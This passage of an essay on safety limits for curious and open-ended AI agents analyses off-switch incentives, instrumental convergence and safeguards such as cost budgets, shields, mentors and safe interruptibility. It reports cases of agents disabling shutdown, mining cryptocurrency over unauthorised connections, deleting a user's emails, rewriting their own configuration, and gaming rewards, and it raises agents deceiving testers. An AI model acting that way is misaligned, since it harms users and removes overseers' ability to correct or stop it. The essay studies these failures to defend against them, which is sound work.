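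The corridor numbers illustrate an agent's incentive to disable its off switch. The agent has a discount factor of 0.99, expects a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good, and could disable the switch without penalty.

| What the agent still expects to gain | Value of staying on | Gain from disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity reward of 0.05 per step, without end | 5 | 0.5 |
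| Task reward of 1, ten steps away | 0.904 | 0.09 |
| Nothing, because the task is finished | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment would create the same incentive even more directly. An agent that is off has only one possible future, whatever it would have chosen, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

This matters only for an agent that understands the switch and plans that far ahead. The game-playing agents and robot arms in the experiments on exploration bonuses did neither. Byrnes is reasoning about future systems, and he expects the current routine to keep working for a while.

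Curiosity seems a weak safeguard for humanity. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Elon Musk's view that a curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. But a kitchen robot that finds breaking glass interesting might break glasses, and an agent could harm people because it finds the results interesting. It might also have no interest in people. In *Two subsystems*, an earlier post in the same series as the π example, Byrnes suggests that an agent with an undirected curiosity drive might become absorbed in the shapes of clouds and ignore people completely.

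### Information as a means

Byrnes also offers the main reply to his own worry. He expects an agent to need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows too little to tell which information is useful. Later it can seek information because doing so has helped it before. An agent trying to invent a better solar cell would run experiments and look into surprising results without any reward for curiosity. Designers could turn the drive off at that stage, which he thinks would make the agent more capable.

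Information that serves only as a means has a value that depends on the task:

value of looking = expected result after looking − expected result of acting now

A robot has to fetch a plate and believes, with 80% confidence, that the plates are in the left of two cupboards. Finding one at the first try is worth 1 and missing is worth 0, so looking before choosing a cupboard is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Once the robot knows where the plates are, looking again is worth nothing. If its owner wants a cup instead, and both cupboards contain cups, looking for the plates is worth nothing from the start. A reward for information gain would give the robot 0.72 bits for locating the plates, whether its owner wants a plate or a cup.

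Exploration for the task's sake ends when the task no longer needs it, provided that looking carries some penalty. A robot that is 99.9% sure a plate is clean still gains 0.001 by checking. If checking carries no penalty and the robot's camera always leaves a little doubt, the robot may never put the plate away.

Turning off the drive at the right time is also hard. Byrnes expects that developers would have to find that time by trial and error, and he has no good answer for how to do this safely with agents that might deceive their testers. Removing the reward also may not remove the taste for exploring, since an agent's value estimates still include old bonuses. Byrnes notes that people avoid addictive drugs partly because they don't want to become addicts. A capable agent that had come to value exploring might similarly object to losing that value.

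Even an agent with no drive to explore has some reason to resist being switched off. In the table above, the agent with an unfinished task gains 0.09 by disabling the switch. Whether an agent wants to cure cancer or build a solar cell, it will usually do better if it stays on, learns more and acquires money and influence. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The incentive depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks, and an agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to invest in power. A payoff of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth 0.37 with a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.00004 with a factor of 0.99.

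An agent may also have no right to information that would be useful. An agent planning a dinner party, for example, could learn a lot about the guests' tastes from their private messages. Reading them would serve the task, and unless the task reward penalizes invading privacy, the agent has no incentive to avoid it. Purely instrumental exploration is safer than curiosity because it can end, but that doesn't limit what the agent does before then.

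### Systems that people build to surprise them

Open-ended systems are also hard to control because their designers specify the product only indirectly. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what a designer ideally wants, the incentives she programs, and the incentives the resulting agents come to have. In ordinary training, the programmed incentive is close to the ideal. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the programmed incentive is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good.

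Ecoffet and his co-authors use biological evolution as their main example. It favoured survival and reproduction, and produced people with appetites that once served those ends. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and many use birth control. But they also credit this gap between what evolution favoured and what people do with much of what people value, including justice, love and intellectual life. That is a fair point about humanity, but the owner of a cleaning robot would probably not want its goals to drift away from cleaning.

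The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads devastated wildlife and left the pest alone. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring the problem directly by running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. Cloos and colleagues ran a rough version of this test in their island experiment, in which identical agents diverged.

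The paper also suggests a test in which a robot must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the robot has to recognise a bad behaviour before it has any experience of it, which is also the reason behind the "Try Everything" lemma. The paper acknowledges that it offers few confident recommendations.

Open-ended systems are hard to control, but Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that AI needs open-endedness to go beyond human abilities. They call a system open-ended if its products are both new to an observer and possible for that observer to learn from. They argue that researchers should pursue safety together with open-endedness rather than stop, because a safety solution may depend on how the system works. They call safety a minimum specification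 for any system worth building.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, use the same definition to argue for more caution. Let L(Mₜ, Aₛ) be the average error of an observer who stops watching at time t and then predicts what the system will produce at a later time s. The system is novel if, for every later time s, there is a still later time u at which the error is larger:

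L(Mₜ, Aₛ) < L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)

It is learnable if an observer who watches until s predicts the product at u better than one who stopped at t:

L(Mₛ, Aᵤ) < L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)

From the first condition, Sheth's team conclude that a safety test at time t can't vouch for everything that comes later.

That conclusion is right but narrower than it may look, because products that are harder to predict need not be more harmful. A program that composed ever stranger melodies would satisfy both conditions and never hurt anyone. The danger has to come from what the system can do, such as run code or handle chemicals, and the definition doesn't mention that. The second condition also helps overseers, because those who keep watching keep getting better at predicting. Together, the two conditions support continuous monitoring instead of a single test before release.

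Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples but don't prove it, and some safeguards seem to reduce speed and novelty very little. The sandbox around the island agents, for example, took away nothing they needed to explore the island.

Sheth's team answer several objections. Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. The team reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last outside it. Others point out that open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by generating varied attacks to test a model against. The team accept this but say that the same methods can produce failures that nobody tested for. Others fear that caution will slow useful work, and the team reply that they want early analysis of the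 risks, not broad limits on development.

### When trial and error crossed a limit

The clearest incident during training involved ROME, a language model trained to do programming work with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' report on the model, describes how a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several runs and coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. The model had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

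This was neither part of the assigned tasks nor needed to complete them. The first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves, as one would expect if subversion doesn't necessarily lower the task reward.

The cause is less clear. The developers mention no curiosity reward in their account of the incident, so there is no sign that an intrinsic drive was responsible. They call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually means that an action serves some further aim, but mining cryptocurrency doesn't fix a bug, and they say the tasks could be done without it. Pressure to complete the tasks might still explain some of the network activity, if the model was looking for anything that could help.

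Chance followed by reinforcement is at least as plausible. A model that has read a great deal about computers will occasionally produce a strange command. If it does so once in 10,000 episodes, a million episodes will contain about 100 cases. When one of those episodes happens to succeed, training can reinforce the strange command along with the useful ones. The irregular timing is weak evidence against a steadily strengthening habit. A better test would repeat the same tasks many times and check whether episodes with violations earned more reward. If they did, task pressure would be the more likely cause.

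The developers responded by building training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job that the model could finish faster by altering protected system files. They paired these tasks with safe solutions for the model to learn from.

Older cases have a simpler explanation. Byrnes recalls a program that learned to survive in *Tetris* by pausing the game forever, and a boat-racing agent that drove in circles collecting points instead of following the course. Both did something nobody wanted, but they broke no explicit rule and were maximising the task reward as their designers had written it.

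Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a widely used software agent, that happened during use, not training. In the first, the agent was working through a user's email when its memory filled up. The software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Neither curiosity nor exploration caused this, because the agent was still pursuing its task but had lost a limit on how to do it. The cause of the second incident is harder to judge. An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour.

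Curiosity is a plausible cause mainly in the early runs of the island experiment, where agents without a task went looking beyond their island. That incident was also among the mildest. As far as the published accounts show, the others involved no curiosity bonus that could have been reduced.

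## Which limits hold however curious the agent is?

Lowering a curiosity bonus can't prevent harm that has another cause, as most of those incidents did. Designers can instead limit what an agent may do, whatever its reason. Such limits don't depend on how heavily curiosity is weighted, but they rely on things that can fail, such as a list of harms or a model of the world.

### A budget for harm

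In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer writes a second signal, the cost c, alongside the reward. The cost is above zero when something bad happens and is never negative. The agent then has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the policy's expected return from rewards, J_c(π) is its expected discounted sum of costs, and d is the budget. The reward can include any amount of curiosity. Multiplying the curiosity bonus by ten may change which of the permitted policies the agent prefers, but it doesn't add any policy to the permitted set.

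However, the budget limits only the average. Suppose each broken glass counts as 1 against the kitchen robot's budget of 0.05 per evening, ignoring discounting. The robot stays within the budget if it breaks one glass every 20 evenings, or if it breaks nothing for 399 evenings and then 20 glasses on the 400th. If the designer counts a kitchen fire as 100 glasses, the budget allows one fire every 2,000 evenings, or about every five and a half years. If the robot's exploration drive rewards breaking glass, the robot has a reason to use the whole budget.

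*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly express whether an agent stays within budget on each request. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many broken glasses equal one fire. But a limit of 0.1% per evening still allows a 63% chance of at least one fire in 1,000 evenings.

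*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a budget of zero makes the limit a hard constraint. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if the agent never incurs any. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the budget should be zero wherever any cost means a catastrophe. Most research uses a positive budget, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tests.

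Existing methods handle a zero budget badly. Some turn the constraint into a penalty, which leaves the agent unsafe if the penalty is small and barely able to do its task if it is large. Others cut costs as fast as possible whenever the agent is over budget, and often produce a safe policy that achieves little. SB-TRPO requires each update to make at least a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction it could. If an update could cut the cost from 10 to 6 and the fraction is 0.7, it has to bring the cost to 7.2 or less, and the remaining freedom can be used to improve the reward. Wagner's team prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in any finite world where that is possible. Until then the agent keeps causing harm, so they assume it trains in a simulator or somewhere else it can do no damage.

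### Staying within the budget while learning

A robot that learns in someone's home has to respect the limit on every attempt. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy, which they derive from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a more adventurous policy act, but checks before each step that

cost so far + estimated cost of taking this action and then acting cautiously < d

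If the estimated total for an action exceeds the budget, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate is deliberately high because it includes a penalty proportional to σ, the uncertainty of the agent's model. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has already used 0.6. An action estimated to use another 0.3, with a penalty of 0.05, brings the total to 0.95, so the agent takes it. A less familiar action with the same estimate but a penalty of 0.2 would bring the total to 1.1, so the cautious policy acts instead.

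SOOPER's curiosity bonus is also proportional to σ, so an unfamiliar action is both more attractive to the agent and more likely to trigger the cautious policy. Both effects shrink as the agent learns, so it can gradually explore more of the world. The safety proof holds for any exploring policy, so a larger bonus doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the trained car earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks where the environment behaved differently from the one the cautious policy had trained in.

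The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the cautious policy is safe and the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. The budget is an average, so the fire example still applies. Wendl's team leave two problems for later work, both of which affect a household robot: the lack of guarantees about particular dangerous states, and the inability to start afresh after each attempt.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the agent tries over T updates keeps a safety margin. If δ is 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is 99% for 1,000 updates but zero for 100,000, so a robot that learns for years needs a far smaller δ.

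*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers an agent that explores before anyone has stated their preferences. During an initial estimation phase, each episode may exceed the safety limit by a bounded amount. After that, every policy the agent runs while exploring is safe with high probability. But the bound on the first phase's length grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so ten times as many states could mean a hundred times as many possibly unsafe episodes.

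### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a program that checks each action against a model of the environment and blocks the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A shield placed before the learner gives it only safe actions to choose from, while one placed after replaces any unsafe action the learner picks. The shield doesn't use the reward, so it works the same way however curious the agent is.

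An agent has to avoid states that could lead to an accident it can't prevent, as well as immediate accidents. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has some way of acting that keeps it in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. By this definition, a robot rushing toward a closed door with a tray of glasses is already in an unsafe state if someone could open the door too late for the robot to stop.

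Where no action is perfectly safe, a shield can use a probability threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Before training starts, a program generates a model from the simulated environment and calculates once the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava. The paper compares training with shields at various thresholds to training without a shield. In a second world, the shield assumes that an opponent will make the most harmful moves it can, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by getting caught.

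Risks below the threshold still add up, so curiosity can increase the total. An agent that finds the edge of the lava interesting will take more of the permitted risks.

A shield's weak point is its model of the environment. A grid world's program contains all its rules, but nobody has such a program for a kitchen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* assumes that the designer has built a suitable abstraction of the environment. If the model treats a wet floor like a dry one, the shield will let the robot turn quickly on it with a full tray. If the model includes people and walls but not glasses, the shield won't stop the robot from dropping glasses. Such errors are more likely to matter with a curious robot, because it seeks out situations in which nobody has checked the model.

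We can rely on cruder limits while knowing less about the environment. If a gripper's motor is too weak to crush a hand, we don't need a model of the room to know that the gripper won't crush one.

### Safety first, then the task, then curiosity

A designer can also rank the agent's rewards, much as a strict hierarchy ranks a robot's purposes. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can learn to follow such a ranking. It learns a separate value estimate Qᵢ for each reward. In each state it starts with every available action and goes through the rewards in order of priority, keeping only the actions for which

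Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ (highest Qᵢ among the remaining actions) − τ

Here τ is a tolerance for near-ties. When safety ranks first, the task second and curiosity third, curiosity affects the choice only among actions that are about equally good for safety and the task.

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned these values for three ways of putting a glass on a shelf:

| Action | Safety | Task | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
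| Use the usual grip | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.1 |
| Try a new grip | 0.989 | 0.895 | 0.6 |
| Toss the glass from one gripper to the other | 0.950 | 0.920 | 1.0 |

With no tolerance, the robot uses the usual grip. The two grips may be equally safe, but the robot estimates their values from noisy experience, so the estimates will almost never match exactly and curiosity will almost never affect the choice.

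With τ = 0.01, both grips pass the safety and task tests, and the robot tries the new one. If τ is raised to 0.05, tossing the glass also passes both tests, and the robot does that because it scores highest on curiosity. The robot has given up 0.04 of safety for curiosity, which the ranking was supposed to prevent. Such losses can accumulate over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that the long-run loss in the top-ranked reward is at most τ / (1 − γ). When τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1, which equals one broken glass if breaking a glass lowers the safety reward by 1.

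The proof that the agent learns to follow the ranking exactly requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. The designer generally can't know that gap in advance. Taken literally, the condition also rules out ties, and without ties safety alone would choose every action. Presumably it is meant to cover only actions whose values differ.

Putting safety first may also keep an agent from doing its task. Standing still is often the safest thing a robot can do, and with a small tolerance it may be the only option left. Something like this may have happened in one of Skalse's tests, a grid world with unsafe squares, where the safest agent earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents earned the most reward of the constrained methods there and were about as safe as two of the competing agents.

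At a simulated road junction, all the agents collided about as often as one that acted at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. An owner might prefer a robot that stops when it can't find a safe way to do its job.

None of these tests included a curiosity reward. The ranking also applies only to the final policy. To reach it, the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, a requirement that makes exploration fatal in a world with irreversible mistakes.

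### Letting a person go first

Cohen and Hutter, who helped prove the theorem on fatal exploration, have also proposed an agent that leaves risky exploration to a mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent has a large set of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than that worst case, or if the worst case has a value of zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action.

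Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be the robot's first kitchen fire. One possible model matches the real world exactly until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts that model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and expects nothing from any plan that starts a fire. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

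1 − (1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the probability that the agent initially gives to that model. The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million, 99% confidence means setting β to 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which makes the true model more probable and so raises w_E.

The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls toward zero. In one example, the agent outperforms a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it ends up taking the better action more than half the time. But the proof doesn't limit how often the agent defers before then, and the calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models.

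The protection also ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor has broken a glass, the agent may break the next one. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do something useful until its mentor has done it first.

A simpler rule is for the robot to ask a person before any step that is new to it. Suppose a robot makes 2,000 decisions a day, 5% of them involve something unfamiliar, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Its owner spends 50 minutes a day answering 100 questions. If a curiosity drive raises the unfamiliar share to 20%, the owner has to answer 400 questions, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. The owner's patience then limits exploration more than any priority weight does.

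Asking only about steps that are both new and irreversible would take much less time. If one in 20 of the new steps is irreversible, the curious robot asks 20 questions a day, which takes ten minutes. But it has to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, which is hardest when the step is new.

People can also approve something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions on their own. This is a good reason to let the mentor choose the action instead of approving the agent's choice, although choosing takes more effort. The rule about asking should also be built into the software around the agent, so that the agent can't lose it as OpenClaw did.

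### Stopping an agent without teaching it to avoid the button

A person who can't check every step may still be able to stop the agent. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes this as part of corrigibility, the problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. But a learning agent may come to avoid being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can change what an agent learns. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. An agent might also learn to disable its shutdown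 button.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone presses a button, a separate policy controls the agent's actions, for example by making a robot stop moving. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. After an action leads to state s′, two common algorithms move their estimate of that action's value toward different targets:

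- Q-learning uses r + γ × (value of the best action in s′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes in s′).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 0.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. Sarsa's target is 0.9 in dry weather and 0 in rain, when someone presses the button. If it rains half the time, the average is 0.45, so a Sarsa robot stays indoors if doing so is worth 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by calculating its target from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it.

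Exploration matters because Q-learning is sure to find the right values only if it keeps trying every action in every state. If the button always worked at the edge of a cliff, the agent could never learn what its other actions do there. The proof therefore requires the button to fail sometimes, though less and less often. In one schedule that works, the agent obeys the button at step t with probability

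1 − c / log t

where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works 93% of the time after a million steps. With c = 0.01, it works 99.93% of the time. For an emergency stop, a designer would do better to give up the proof and have a button that always works. The agent might never learn the best way to behave at the edge of a cliff, but that seems a small loss.

The proof assumes that the reward for each action in each state stays the same, so it doesn't strictly cover a fading novelty bonus. It also assumes that people have designed the right task reward. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. GRPO, which is used to train language models, is one of these methods.

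*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers put stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Operators should be able to slow, pause, isolate or shut down the agent. Whoever controls the environment should also undo the agent's effects when necessary, because a fire started by a robot, for example, can keep burning after the robot is stopped.

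Language-model agents still have trouble adapting when users change their requests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents based on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing a request midway through a task. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that no longer fitted what the user wanted.

### Deciding which remaining risks to accept

Some risk remains under each of these limits. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of open-ended robots should ask when that risk is acceptable, not only try to align the robot more closely with human values. The paper is part of PILLAR-Robots, the EU project that developed the framework of purposes, needs and missions.

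The paper considers two routes to full alignment and rejects both. Designers could try to build a robot that makes moral choices itself, but this might require something like consciousness, and an autonomous robot could still come to hold values that people don't share. Or they could give the robot a set of values to follow, but then someone has to choose those values for everyone. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. People's values also change, and designers may be unable to teach a robot all the exceptions and background assumptions. The paper concludes that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, so incidents will keep happening.

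This argument shows that no robot is likely to satisfy everyone in every situation, but not that a robot with a narrow job must eventually do something its owner objects to. People hardly disagree about whether such a robot should drop the glasses. Still, the rest of the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that some risk will remain.

Van Lier's team sets three conditions for the remaining risk. It must be limited, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether they could recover, and whether small risks add up. It must be justified, which depends on who bears it and who had the power to accept it. A company can't justify a risk merely by accepting it on behalf of its workers. The judgment must also be modifiable as circumstances change. For instance, playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in hotter summers.

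A robot that occasionally chips a plate could pass all three, but one that might leave the gas on could fail the first, no matter how rarely it happened.

The proposed mechanisms form four stages:

1. In system alignment, developers test what the robot can do and make its appearance match. They might remove eyes that can't see, for example.
2. In context alignment, experts on the intended setting list what could go wrong there. They can approve the robot, reject it, or require changes to the robot or its surroundings.
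3. In normative alignment, the robot works in an organisation such as a museum or hospital. Several overseers phase out unwanted behaviour and define an "authorized envelope" of behaviour that the robot may learn.
4. In individual alignment, the robot enters private homes but can learn only within that envelope. Licences, insurance and a team that can remove faulty robots deal with the remaining problems.

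The authorised envelope could limit a curious robot without reducing its curiosity, because the robot could practise anything inside the envelope. But the framework doesn't explain how to enforce this limit. A shield would need a model of the home, and a cost budget would need a cost for each kind of harm, including harms that involve objects no overseer has seen.

A more serious objection is that the first test requires knowledge that the paper says designers lack. The paper rejects evidence-based approaches because they deal with uncertainties, whereas open-ended robots create unknowns. It also warns against relying on imagined scenarios, because nobody knows how probable they are. Yet experts must estimate a risk's likelihood and severity to judge whether it is limited, and the paper admits that their list of possible incidents will be incomplete.

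Trials in organisations would provide some evidence, but not enough to rule out rare disasters. If robots worked in museums for 1,000 days without a serious accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three per 1,000 days. At that rate, robots in a million homes would have 3,000 serious accidents a day. And because the robots keep learning, their later behaviour may differ from anything in the trial.

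Designers can limit how severe a harm would be even when they don't know how likely it is. A light robot with a weak gripper and no access to the gas can do only so much damage, whatever it learns. The early stages should also reveal frequent, minor problems before the robot reaches people's homes. They are much less likely to reveal a rare, irreversible one, and changing the assessment afterwards won't help the people already harmed. A robot powerful enough to cause such harm should therefore fail the first test until its designers can physically prevent that harm.
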